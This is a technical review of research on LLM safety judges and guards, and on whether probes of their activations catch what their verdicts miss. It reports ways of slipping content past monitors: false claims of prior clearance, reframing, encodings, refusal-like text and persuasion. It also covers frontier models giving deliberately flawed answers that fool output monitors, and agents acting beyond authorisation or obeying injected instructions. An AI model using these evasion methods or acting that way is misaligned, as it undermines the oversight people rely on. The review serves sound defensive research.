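The judges so far are mostly small or old. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared eight systems, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three GLM models. The researchers also tested Jev, a judge from TypeSafe AI that writes no text and returns a probability for each answer to predefined questions. Every system received the same content under the same policy, and the researchers measured how often each judge changed its decision when given the same input again. On user requests, the rate was 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 1.0% for Jev.

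Telling the judges to ignore their instructions, or giving them a reason to approve the request, got at most 6% of blocked requests past any of the six main judges. For GPT-6 Astra, the effect was within the noise. Another kind of framing got 56% of blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra and 54% past GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 9% past Jev.

Li and colleagues point out that these may not be mistakes. The framing narrowed the message so that a general explanation would satisfy it. In a follow-up experiment, this narrowing alone reproduced the whole effect on the language-model judges, while the stated purpose alone had no effect. The judges may have assessed the new, milder request. A probe trained to recognise the original harmful request would have appeared to outperform the verdict, but only because its labels no longer matched the question. In the case Zhou and colleagues studied, by contrast, the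 harmful reply was still there in full.

Phishing emails give a cleaner test, because an email remains phishing whatever someone adds to it. A false statement that earlier checks had cleared the email made GPT-6 Astra pass 33% of the phishing emails it had previously caught. The figure was 29% for Jev and 8–11% for the GLM judges. A different framing, about the email's purpose, made Llama Guard 3 pass 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged. Llama Guard 3 gave the same answer every time it received an identical email again, so its changed verdicts were not noise. Robustness evidently depends on the task as well as the judge, and neither a newer model nor safety training guarantees it.

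*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, instead pressured judges after they had given a verdict, as might happen in an automated appeal. It tested nine frontier models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 14 judging tasks. Changes that added no information altered 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. On three safety datasets with yes-or-no verdicts, judges changed 29–44% of their verdicts after ten rounds of a scripted claim that other reviewers disagreed. They changed 70–79% when another language model argued with them and adapted its arguments to their replies.

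Most verdict changes were away from the correct label (56–63% under scripted pressure and 70% against the persuader). These shares don't by themselves show that pressure favours wrong answers, because they depend on how often the judges were right at first. A judge that is right on 60% of items and changes yes-or-no verdicts at random will move away from the right answer in 60% of its changes. The researchers also deliberately chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, while the persuader was about as effective as before.

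Disagreement among the nine judges before any pressure best predicted which verdicts would change. Measuring it requires no access to activations, and the researchers note that they didn't try internal methods.

### Inside a guard that lets harmful text through

No published study appears to have fitted a probe to a judge while framing or style misleads it about a reply. The closest test instead uses an encoding to disguise a harmful request. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a guard that lets such a request through has failed to read it, or has represented the harmful content and returned "safe" anyway.

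The study tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. A linear probe was trained on each guard's activations for the plain requests, then applied unchanged to its activations for the same requests under 19 encodings. A request that the probe classified as harmful but the guard allowed was counted as represented but not blocked.

In the first analysis, the largest result came from an encoding for which the probe recognised 77 of the 100 harmful requests while Llama Guard 3 blocked none. The probe had detected some surface feature that differed between the harmful and harmless requests, rather than hidden knowledge that the requests were harmful. The general-purpose model on which Llama Guard 3 is based couldn't decode any text in that encoding, so the guard almost certainly couldn't either.

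Zhang and colleagues therefore made their checks stricter in steps. The table shows how many of the 19 encodings still gave a usable probe result after each step.

| Requirement | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Beats randomly shuffled test labels | 17 | 12 |
| Also beats labels shuffled among requests of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Also clearly beats results on encodings the base model can't read | 4 | 4 |
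| Also works on requests the probe never saw in plain form | 3 | 4 |

Length accounts for the largest drop, because harmful and harmless requests differed in length and every encoding preserved that difference.

The encoded requests were new to the probe, but its training data included the same requests in plain form, with their labels. The probe could therefore do well by recognising a particular request, without detecting anything harmful about it. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues' last step was to train the probe on half of the plain requests and test it on encoded versions of the other half. Its highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

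A separate check on the verdicts ruled out one more of WildGuard's results. WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless, unencoded requests when they came with the text that normally announced the encoding, but only 25 of 100 harmful requests that were encoded. Its blocking rate was therefore not evidence that it had read the encoded text.

After these checks, one kind of encoding still gave a clear result for both guards. Llama Guard 3 represented but did not block about 8 of every 100 harmful requests, and WildGuard about 7. When the probe had seen the plain versions of the requests, these figures rose to 17 and 23. For genuine ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 requests in 100, but the probe gave no reliable reading. Zhang and colleagues call these cases unmeasured because a linear probe at one position could miss information that the guard represents in another form.

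The remaining 7 or 8 requests are the best evidence that a guard can represent harmful content that its verdict misses, but the comparison still favours the probe. Zhang and colleagues set the probe's threshold for each encoding using the scores of harmless requests in that encoding, while the guard kept its ordinary threshold. If an encoding lowers all of a guard's margins, adjusting the guard's threshold in the same way might recover some of these requests. They also didn't intervene on the activations, so they don't claim that the guard could have used what the probe found.

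In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that many guards treat signs of refusal in a reply as evidence that it is safe, and that smaller guards generally do so more. Suppressing a small number of the guards' internal components greatly reduced the resulting errors. The guards still detected ordinary harmful content about as well as before and still recognised real refusals. This gives some evidence that guards can have usable internal information about harm even when refusal-like text misleads their verdicts.

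This is stronger evidence than a probe's score in one respect, because the guard's own output was often correct once the misleading influence was reduced. The rest of the network must therefore have carried enough information to produce the right verdict. That fits the idea that the refusal cue outweighs evidence of harm. However, suppressing components changes the computation, so a correct verdict afterwards doesn't prove that the network had formed a complete assessment before the change.

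Bowkis and Africa (2026), in *Eliciting Hidden Knowledge from Monitors with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested judges on records of AI agents, including records that another model had rewritten to remove incriminating statements. A probe on the judge's activations generally detected cheating better than the judge's direct yes-or-no answer did. But a classifier that read the judge's written reasoning recovered much of the difference, so some of the information missing from the direct answer was available in text, as with the stricter grading prompt.

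### Probes and text classifiers under attack

Researchers had proposed probes as a defence against manipulation before most of these studies. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) compared simple probes with classifiers that read text, and found that the probes were about as accurate and held up better under attack. Their errors were also largely unrelated, so using both could catch more than either alone. These results support using probes, but they provide little evidence about hidden knowledge in judges, because the study compared separate monitors rather than a judge's activations with its own verdict. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* also shows that attacks can defeat probes.

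*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) found that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors or are otherwise harmless in practice. These answers misled every output-based monitor tested, so the monitors counted failed attacks as successful. Linear probes on the models' activations reliably detected the dishonest answers. The researchers checked the probes on tasks with verifiable outcomes and used the probes' directions to steer the models' behaviour.

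Those probes read the activations of the model that wrote the answer, not the judge's. The answering model may represent that it is being dishonest, but a judge receives only the text. To recognise the answer as harmless, the judge would have to notice the errors, which can require expert knowledge. Without that knowledge, the judge's activations may contain no correct assessment for a probe to recover, even if a probe on the answering model works well.

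## Judges checking the tool calls and code of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are software that can send messages, make payments or run code. A judge overseeing an agent reads its trajectory, a record of the instructions, the description of each available tool, the agent's calls and their results. The judge has to assess actions as well as text, and an action can be dangerous without containing a harmful word.

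Three studies compare verdicts with activations, one on tool calls and two on code. All three use matched pairs that differ little except in what makes one of the two unsafe.

### Unsafe actions without harmful text

In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) describe an agent that is asked to check an invoice and calls a payment tool with the right vendor and amount. No message in the trajectory looks harmful. The call is unsafe only because the user authorised a review, not a payment. Jiao and Anderson call this unsafe tool use and distinguish it from harmful content, which is visible in the request or the answer itself.

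Jiao and Anderson took their tool-use pairs from a benchmark that *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) built by editing trajectories in which an agent had completed its task correctly. Each edit introduces one of twelve risks. Jiao and Anderson used the two types of edit that only delete information from the description of the tool the agent calls. In one pair, the agent logs in to a user's Twitter account. The safe version of the tool's description names the two inputs "username" and "password" and explains both. The unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" and explains neither, so nothing shows which input should receive the password. The eight messages, the 31 other tool descriptions and the call are identical. Other edits remove a unit or a data type. Without "USD" in the description, for example, an agent might assume that a price is in euros.

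This gave 180 pairs. For harmful content, Jiao and Anderson matched 258 pairs of simulated conversations with the same setting, tools and user, but in which only one agent produced something harmful. In one pair, a user asks how to turn a drone into a weapon, and one agent refuses while the other complies.

### What the guards' margins miss

Jiao and Anderson tested two content moderation guards, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, and the guard presented in *AgentDoG* (2026), which was trained specifically on agent trajectories. They didn't test its successor, described in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026). They compared the verdict margins within each pair. On harmful content, the unsafe member had the higher margin in more than 70% of pairs for every guard. On tool use, all three guards were at or below chance, which a badly placed threshold can't explain.

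At each layer, they then averaged the difference between the last-token activations of the unsafe and safe members over four fifths of the pairs, and used the resulting direction to rank the two members of each remaining pair. The best direction in the guards ordered 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly, and the best direction in the general-purpose models from which the guards were made ordered 98% correctly.

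The deletions shorten the prompt, so the direction might have reflected only that some description was incomplete. To check, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, matched for length and position in the list. In Qwen3-4B, the direction ranked the unsafe version above the original in 98.1% of pairs, but the version with the irrelevant edit ranked above the original in only 54.4%. The unsafe version ranked above the irrelevantly edited one in 95.6%. The model must therefore have connected the call with the description of the tool it used, and the guards' margins don't reflect that connection.

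These results don't show that the guards judged the calls to be dangerous. A direction that represented "the tool just called is poorly documented" would pass all of these tests, because every edit deletes documentation and the researchers fitted and tested the direction on the same two types of edit. A short program that checked the called tool for missing types and explanations could probably sort many of the pairs too. The signal was also stronger in the general models, which weren't trained as guards but need to keep track of tool descriptions to use tools.

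The labels are also a problem. Nobody reran the agents after the edits, so a trajectory counts as "unsafe" if it contains a hazard that Chen and colleagues defined, even if nothing went wrong. A guard trained to moderate content may never have learned to treat a missing explanation as unsafe. If so, it was applying a different standard from the one used for the labels, while the direction was learned from the labels themselves.

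Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it is told to look for. When they asked for a plain safe-or-unsafe verdict on trajectories with all twelve risks, Qwen3Guard-4B flagged only 12% of the unsafe ones. The general-purpose Qwen3-4B flagged 84% of the unsafe trajectories but cleared only 11% of the harmless ones. With prompts of this kind, Qwen3-4B's balanced accuracy was at best 51%. It reached 81%, without training or access to activations, when the prompt asked it to choose among broad categories of risk.

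Those trajectories weren't matched pairs, so the better prompt might still fail on the 180 pairs. Jiao and Anderson left general-purpose judges out of their comparison because the results would depend on the prompt and on how much reasoning it allowed. They are right, but without those judges in the comparison, poor prompting could still explain the gap.

Chen and colleagues also found that a judge's success on their benchmark correlated strongly with its skill at handling structured data (0.79) but hardly at all with its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Being good at recognising harmful text evidently doesn't make a model good at checking tool calls.

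### Why one direction can't cover both risks

The geometry of the guards' activations fits these results. In all three guards, the output direction that sets the verdict margin was clearly aligned with the direction for harmful content, but barely more aligned with the direction for unsafe tool use than a random direction would be. Moving along one direction doesn't change the score along a perpendicular one, so a guard's activations can reflect a difference in tool use without any change in its margin. Jiao and Anderson describe this geometry but don't claim that it causes the errors.

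The directions for the two risks were also nearly perpendicular in the general models. Noise in the estimates doesn't explain this, because directions for the same risk, estimated from separate halves of the pairs, had a cosine similarity of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Let $v_c$ be a direction of length one for harmful content and $v_t$ a perpendicular one for unsafe tool use. A probe that combines them has the direction

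$$w = a\,v_c + b\,v_t .$$

If the unsafe member of a tool-use pair lies a distance $\delta$ further along $v_t$, its score rises by $b\,\delta$. A probe trained only on harmful content has $b$ close to zero and misses the difference. A probe with positive values for both $a$ and $b$ responds to either risk. One linear probe can therefore cover both, provided that its training data contain both. (A guard can also separate the questions in its output. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes one that assesses in turn whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack by a third party, and whether the call is safe.)

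The two sets of pairs came from different benchmarks, which might explain why their directions differ. Jiao and Anderson therefore repeated the comparison within one benchmark, ATBench. They first removed the direction that separated all unsafe trajectories from harmless ones, then fitted a readout for each of the two risks. Each readout had an AUROC of 0.75–0.78 on its own risk and 0.30–0.37 on the other.

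This looks decisive, but the removal step may have produced much of it. Let $d_t$ and $d_c$ be the average differences between each type of unsafe trajectory and the harmless ones, with $n_t$ and $n_c$ examples of each type. If the removed direction was a difference of averages, as elsewhere in the study, it was proportional to $n_t d_t + n_c d_c$. What remains of the two differences must then satisfy

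$$n_t\,d_t' + n_c\,d_c' = 0,$$

so they point in opposite directions however similar they were at first. A score below 0.5 on the other risk is what one would expect. The near-zero similarity between the original directions is better evidence, though a missing explanation and advice on weapons have so little in common that separate directions for them aren't surprising. There are also broader reasons to doubt that a model has any unique direction for harm.

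### How TACIT works

Jiao and Anderson used these findings to build a detector called TACIT. It runs a general-purpose model, either Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, on the full trajectory, including the tool descriptions, without changing the model's weights. It takes the last token's vector and the average vector over all tokens at one layer, joins the two, and rescales each number using the training data. A logistic regression then converts the result into a probability that the trajectory is unsafe. They chose the layer using validation data, and for Qwen it was layer 22 of 36.

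The refined version first fits a probe at each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keeps the numbers with the largest weights. It then trains another classifier on the numbers kept from many layers and combines several such classifiers into one score.

TACIT's model is never asked about safety and never gives a verdict, so its advantage over the guards is a difference between systems, not a gap between one judge's activations and its own verdict.

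The training and test data came from six benchmarks with 9,487 trajectories in all. Jiao and Anderson measured performance with macro-F1, which computes F1 once for the unsafe class and once for the safe class and averages the two:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F1_{\text{unsafe}} + F1_{\text{safe}}\big).$$

Qwen3Guard scored a macro-F1 of 34.7% on TraceSafe, little better than a guard that calls every trajectory safe. Such a guard would have an F1 of 0% on the unsafe class, because it finds no unsafe trajectories, and 68% on the safe class, because 52% of the trajectories are safe. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, which is 34%.

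The table gives the average macro-F1 over the six benchmarks, in percent. In the second column, the guards' thresholds were refitted on labelled data from each benchmark. In the last column, TACIT was trained on five benchmarks and tested on the sixth, while the guards ran as released on the same trajectories.

| System | Ordinary test | Threshold refitted | Benchmark held out |
|---|---|---|---|
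| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 54.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 52.2 | 60.9 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 65.5 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, linear probe on Qwen | 80.7 | – | 62.6 |
| TACIT, refined, on Qwen | 86.2 | – | 65.7 |
| TACIT, linear probe on Llama | 81.6 | – | 58.3 |
| TACIT, refined, on Llama | 85.4 | – | 63.5 |

On the ordinary test, the linear probe on Qwen beat the best guard by 18.4 points, or 15.2 after the guard's threshold was refitted. When TACIT had not been trained on the benchmark, the lead shrank to 1.5 points for the linear probe and 4.6 for the refined version. The linear probe on Llama did worse than AgentDoG. Most of the original lead evidently came from training on labelled examples from the benchmark being tested.

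TraceSafe shows this most clearly. The linear probe on Qwen scored 77.5 macro-F1 there after training on part of the benchmark, but only 41.7 without it. The refined version fell from 86.5 to 48.3, about the same as Llama Guard's 48.2. A direction could correctly order nearly all of the matched tool-use pairs, which also came from TraceSafe. Yet probes trained on other kinds of unsafe trajectory mostly failed to detect these hazards. Part of the drop may come from a threshold that didn't suit the new data, since macro-F1 depends on the threshold. But the drop is hard to reconcile with a general representation of unsafe tool use that any good probe could read.

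The held-out results still partly favour TACIT. AgentDoG's developers built ATBench with the same method as AgentDoG's training data, and they also evaluated AgentDoG on R-Judge and part of ASSEBench. On these three benchmarks, the refined version of TACIT on Qwen tied with AgentDoG at 77.5, without having trained on the benchmark it was tested on. It led by 9.2 points on the other three.

### The same labels for the verdict

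Jiao and Anderson also fine-tuned all the weights of both models to write "safe" or "unsafe", using the same training trajectories as the probes so that the comparison would be fairer to the verdicts. They then fitted probes to the fine-tuned models as well.

| Method, average macro-F1 | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, linear probe | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| Original model, refined readout | 86.2 | 85.4 |
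| Fine-tuned model, written verdict | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| Fine-tuned model, linear probe | 84.3 | 85.4 |
| Fine-tuned model, refined readout | 86.5 | 87.0 |

The fine-tuned model's verdict scores about four points higher than a linear probe on the original model. The difference is much larger on TraceSafe, where the fine-tuned verdicts score 89.6 and 95.0 and the probes score 77.5 and 79.7. Once fine-tuning has taught the model what the labels mean, a linear probe on its activations is, on average, no more accurate than its written verdict.

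The refined readout still beats the fine-tuned verdicts by 2.3 and 1.2 points, both statistically significant gains. It combines information from many layers, so some useful information apparently remains outside the verdict. But it is also a larger classifier with its own training, and the gains are small next to the original 18-point lead. It nearly matches full fine-tuning with much less training, so its practical appeal lies more in efficiency than in revealing hidden knowledge.

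TACIT's refined version is based on SIREN, an earlier detector for harmful text from *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). SIREN also selects the most useful numbers from each layer. It gives more weight to layers whose own probes did well and feeds the selected numbers into a small neural network. On seven benchmarks of harmful requests and answers, SIREN on Qwen3-4B averaged a macro-F1 of 86.7%, compared with 83.4% for Qwen3Guard-4B, a guard made from the same model. On Llama-3.1-8B, SIREN scored 86.3%, compared with 77.0% for Llama Guard 3.

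Probes on single layers of Qwen3-4B did best in the middle of the network, but even there reached only around 79%, below Qwen3Guard's written verdict. So for ordinary harmful text, a good guard's verdict was better than a simple probe, and SIREN's lead came from combining layers. SIREN had trained on other examples from the same seven benchmarks, while the guards ran as released. But SIREN also beat the guards on a benchmark it hadn't trained on, which was made from other models' written reasoning.

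### Detecting the attack instead of the action

Many unsafe trajectories begin with a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The agent may obey or ignore them. A probe that detects only the injected text will look accurate if most of the harmless examples contain no injection.

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B working as an agent. A probe trained to separate unsafe trajectories from all others perfectly distinguished attacked trajectories from clean ones, even when the agent had ignored the attack. Among attacked trajectories, its AUROC for predicting whether the agent would obey was only 0.63. Sinha then trained probes only on attacked trajectories, using activations from before the unsafe call. The best one reached 0.853, but a classifier that counted words and word pairs in the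 text reached 0.855.

These probes read the agent itself. A judge has an easier task because it reads a finished record that includes the action, but a probe on the judge could still use the same shortcut. Jiao and Anderson use trajectories from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, and include attacks that the agent ignored, so a probe can't succeed there just by detecting an injection. But they don't report how well a simple text classifier would do with the same labels.

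One of the paper's examples shows why that control would be useful. A patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent later changes them without permission. TACIT's score was already 0.81 after the patient's request, before the agent had done anything, and was 0.88 at the end. The high final score was correct, but most of it came from the subject of the request.

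### Vulnerable functions and their fixes

Judges also review code that agents write. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) tested five open models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, as reviewers of Python functions. The functions came in pairs, with one version containing a known security flaw and the other containing the developers' fix.

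Wiryadi trained a probe for each model on functions with four types of flaw, including SQL injection, which lets an attacker's text run as a database command. Wiryadi then tested the probes on publicly disclosed flaws of other types from other projects. In 147 cases, the developers had fixed the flaw by changing a single function, so the flawed and fixed versions can be compared directly.

The reviewers answered YES or NO to whether a function contained a vulnerability, either with no examples, with a few worked examples, or after reasoning step by step. Wiryadi recorded both the written answer and the probability of YES calculated from the logits. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each graded score ranked the vulnerable function above its fix.

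| Reviewer | Logits, no examples | Logits, with examples | Logits, after reasoning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.8 | 44.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49.0 | 56.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 33.6 | 35.4 | 44.7 | 60.8 |
| Devstral-Small | 48.6 | 45.6 | 53.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 50.3 | 49.3 | 56.2 | 63.4 |

The probe scored above chance and above every version of the logits for all five models. Its lead over the logits was statistically significant for three models without examples, four with examples, and only DeepSeek-Coder after step-by-step reasoning. With 147 pairs, each probe score is uncertain by about eight points either way, so a lead of three or seven points could be due to chance. The lead across all five models makes a real difference more likely, but the five results aren't independent because they use the same pairs.

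Without examples, DeepSeek-Coder's logits rated the fixed function as riskier than the vulnerable one in about two thirds of pairs. Reversing the ranking would score about 66%, above the probe's 60.8%, though this excludes the 16% of cases where DeepSeek-Coder failed to give a verdict. The logits seem to contain information about which function is which, but in the wrong direction, possibly because fixes often add security checks, which may make code look more security-sensitive. The probe's labels would reveal such a reversal.

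The probe's signal also depends on the type of flaw. It ranked 64–80% of pairs correctly on flaws that overlapped with its training types, but it performed at chance in Wiryadi's preliminary tests on types found mostly in C and C++. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) had found earlier that probes detect vulnerable code better when the prompt contains worked examples.

### Shorter code and added checks

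Wiryadi doesn't report how well length or a simple text classifier would do on these pairs. Fixes tend to add code, so a probe could rank functions by length alone. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) ran a similar comparison with these controls on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions.

The written verdicts of six open models had a paired accuracy of 0.50–0.57, with ties counted as half. Their logits, taken without reasoning, scored 0.45–0.55, and linear probes scored 0.81–0.82. But calling the shorter function in each pair vulnerable scored about 0.9, better than any probe. A classifier that counted the names and symbols in the code scored 0.73.

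Cichoń and Dmitruk then looked at the 564 pairs whose functions differed in length by less than 5%. The median probe across 67 models scored 0.78 on these pairs, and the text classifier scored 0.64. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the probes' scores, and some information was easier to extract from the activations than it was for the classifier to extract from the text. But in the 125 pairs where the fix had removed code, the median probe scored 0.55, close to chance.

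This pattern suggests that the probes had learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add, such as a new check. A model can represent a check without having worked out whether the code was vulnerable before the check was added. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't alter the activations to see whether the verdict would change, so they don't claim that the models use this signal.

They also tried an adapter that answers questions in words about a model's activations and hadn't been trained on these labels. It scored 0.43–0.52 when asked whether the code was vulnerable. It received activations from only the last fifty tokens of a function at one layer, whereas the probes used an average over the whole function, so its failure doesn't show that the information was absent. But the result fits the view that much of the probes' performance came from training on the labels.

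### What the logits keep and the written word loses

In Wiryadi's study, the reviewers gave a vulnerable function and its fixed version the same verdict in 72–97% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt. They answered YES for the vulnerable function and NO for the fixed one in only 1–13%. Suppose a reviewer gives the vulnerable function a 0.82 probability of YES and the fixed one 0.74. Its logits rank the pair correctly, but both verdicts are YES. A threshold between 0.74 and 0.82 would separate the two functions, but the next pair might need a different one.

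The size of this loss depends on what the logits contained. If a share $t$ of pairs get the same word, and a share $c$ of the others are ranked correctly, then paired accuracy with ties counted as half is

$$A = \frac{t}{2} + (1-t)\,c .$$

After reasoning, $t$ was 0.72 to 0.86 and $c$ was 0.40 to 0.65, so $A$ was between 0.47 and 0.54. The logits after reasoning scored 0.45 to 0.58, and the probes scored 0.61 to 0.67. Using the logits instead of the verdict word therefore raises the score by at most a few points, which leaves most of the gap to the probes. Without reasoning, the logits rank nearly every pair, but no better than chance.

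Reasoning can matter more than a graded score. In the study by Cichoń and Dmitruk, Qwen3-14B's written verdicts after reasoning had a paired accuracy of 0.57, while its logits without reasoning had 0.45. Comparing a probe with logits taken without reasoning can therefore exaggerate how much the judge knows but doesn't express.

For tool calls, the guards must lose the information before they write the verdict. Their margins were already at chance on the matched pairs, so reducing the margin to a one-word verdict discarded nothing useful. Either later layers failed to pass on the connection between the call and the tool's description, or the guards had no reason to treat that connection as relevant to safety. The fine-tuning results favour the second explanation, because a model that learned the labels could express the difference in its verdict.

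Stronger models also tend to give a vulnerable function and its fix the same verdict. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 80% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's C and C++ pairs, and GPT-5.2 in 87%. But when Opus gave different verdicts, it was correct about nine times in ten. It could evidently tell some vulnerable functions from their fixes, though these results don't show how many of the other pairs it could have told apart. Some pairs can't be decided from the function alone, because the flaw depends on how the rest of the program calls it. Neither code study ran the more direct test of showing the judge both versions together and asking which one is vulnerable, which would remove the need for a threshold.

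## Whether a harm probe reads what the model itself uses

The strongest objection to the claim that judges have hidden knowledge is that a judge may not use the signal a probe finds to reach its verdict. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a model's activations contain no information that its input lacks, so a successful probe shows only that the model has arranged that information in a form the probe can easily read.

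*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a vision model that counts objects. Probes could read the count from the objects' final-layer activations, but swapping those activations did not affect the answer. Swapping the middle-layer activations did change the answer, although probes could read little of the count there. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a final-layer probe picked the right answer on 73.9% of the trials where the model had output a wrong one. The paper calls this information "present but not used", though the model may have used it but given more weight to something else.

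### Two harm directions in the same model

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of 12 small language models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models read the requests but gave no verdicts, so the study is about what activations can contain, not about judges' mistakes. Directions fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests reached an average AUROC of 0.982 on new requests, some from collections not used for fitting. Llorente-Saguer first had to strip the final punctuation, because the harmful requests used for fitting all ended in a full stop and the harmless ones mostly didn't. That difference alone gave an AUROC above 0.99.

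A request has many tokens, so the researcher has to choose how to reduce their activations to one vector. One option is to use the activations at the last token of the formatted prompt. Another is max-pooling, which takes the highest value in each dimension across all tokens. For two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 2), max-pooling gives (3, 2), which doesn't match the model's activations at either token.

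In the four instruction-tuned models, max-pooled and last-token vectors from the same prompts and layer gave harm directions 73° apart on average. Each direction still detected harm in the other kind of vector, with an average AUROC of 0.983 for the max-pooled direction on last-token vectors and 0.940 for the last-token direction on max-pooled vectors.

Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from both kinds of vector and fitted new directions to what remained. The table gives AUROC before and after the removal.

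| Model | Last token, before | Last token, after | Max-pooled, before | Max-pooled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.929 | 0.949 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.988 | 0.802 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.999 | 0.601 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.994 | 0.729 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

Detection from max-pooled vectors evidently doesn't need the last-token direction. The large drop for last-token vectors looks like evidence that the harm signal lay along a single direction, but much of it follows from arithmetic. The removed direction was the difference between the two class averages. Removing it makes the averages equal on the training data, which leaves a linear classifier little to work with, however many copies of the signal there were. (For Llama, the paper also reports a figure of 0.813 from what appears to be the same test.)

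These removals changed only the recorded vectors. The models never ran with either direction removed, so the results can't show which one they use, if they use either. Llorente-Saguer accepts this limit and concludes that a probe finds a direction suited to one way of extracting activations, not the unique feature the model computes with.

### What an angle means in a thousand dimensions

The angle $\theta$ between two directions $w$ and $v$ satisfies

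$$\cos\theta = \frac{w\cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between them averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. The models in this study use vectors with 896 to 2,048 dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.031, so about 95% of random pairs are between 86° and 94° apart. Llorente-Saguer's harm directions were on average 88° from a random direction.

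The two harm directions are 73° apart. Their cosine is 0.29, about nine standard deviations from zero, so they overlap much more than chance would produce. The overlap is still small, because only about 8.5% of one direction's squared length (the squared cosine) lies along the other.

Both can still separate the classes if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages are a distance $\Delta$ apart, and requests scatter around them normally with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A probe at an angle $\theta$ to the line between the averages then has

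$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\cos\theta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\Delta$ is eight times $\sigma$, a probe 73° off the line still scores 0.95.

A model may also store the same information more than once. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a label $y$ stored twice, as $h=(y,y)$. A probe can recover $y$ perfectly from either copy, although the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular. The later layers may use only one copy, and training a probe on the labels doesn't reveal which.

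### What steering, removal and patching can prove

Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, shows whether movement along it can change the behaviour. Removing the direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Patching, which copies activations from another run, tests whether the difference between the runs passes through that place. A researcher can patch a whole vector or only the part along one direction. With $w$ of length one, patching from run A into run B gives

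$$h_B' = h_B + (w\cdot h_A - w\cdot h_B)\,w .$$

Results on judges have been mixed. Steering shifted the verdicts of the judges Jang and colleagues studied, but Maiya and colleagues found that removing their probe's direction barely changed their judges' verdicts.

All three tests can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three internal numbers. Let the input $x$ be 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The network computes $h=(x,0,x)$ and outputs $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The first number contains the label but has no effect on the output, the second is always 0, and the third determines the output. The table shows what each test finds.

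| Direction | Probe reads the label | Steering changes output | Patching changes output | Removal changes output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | yes | no | no | no |
| $h_2$ | no | yes | no | no |
| $h_3$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ combined | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Steering along $h_2$ changes the network's output even though the network doesn't use $h_2$ in ordinary runs. Without steering, $h_2$ is 0 for every request, but adding 1 to it changes the output for a harmless request from −1 to 1.

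The combined direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, passes every test. Patching along it from a harmful run into a harmless one turns $(-1,0,-1)$ into $(0,1,-1)$, and the output becomes 1. Removing it from a harmful run turns $(1,0,1)$ into $(0.5,-0.5,1)$, and the output becomes 0. Both interventions convert variation in $h_1$, which the network ignores, into activity in $h_2$, which is normally zero. So even when removing a direction changes the output, that doesn't prove the network normally uses that direction.

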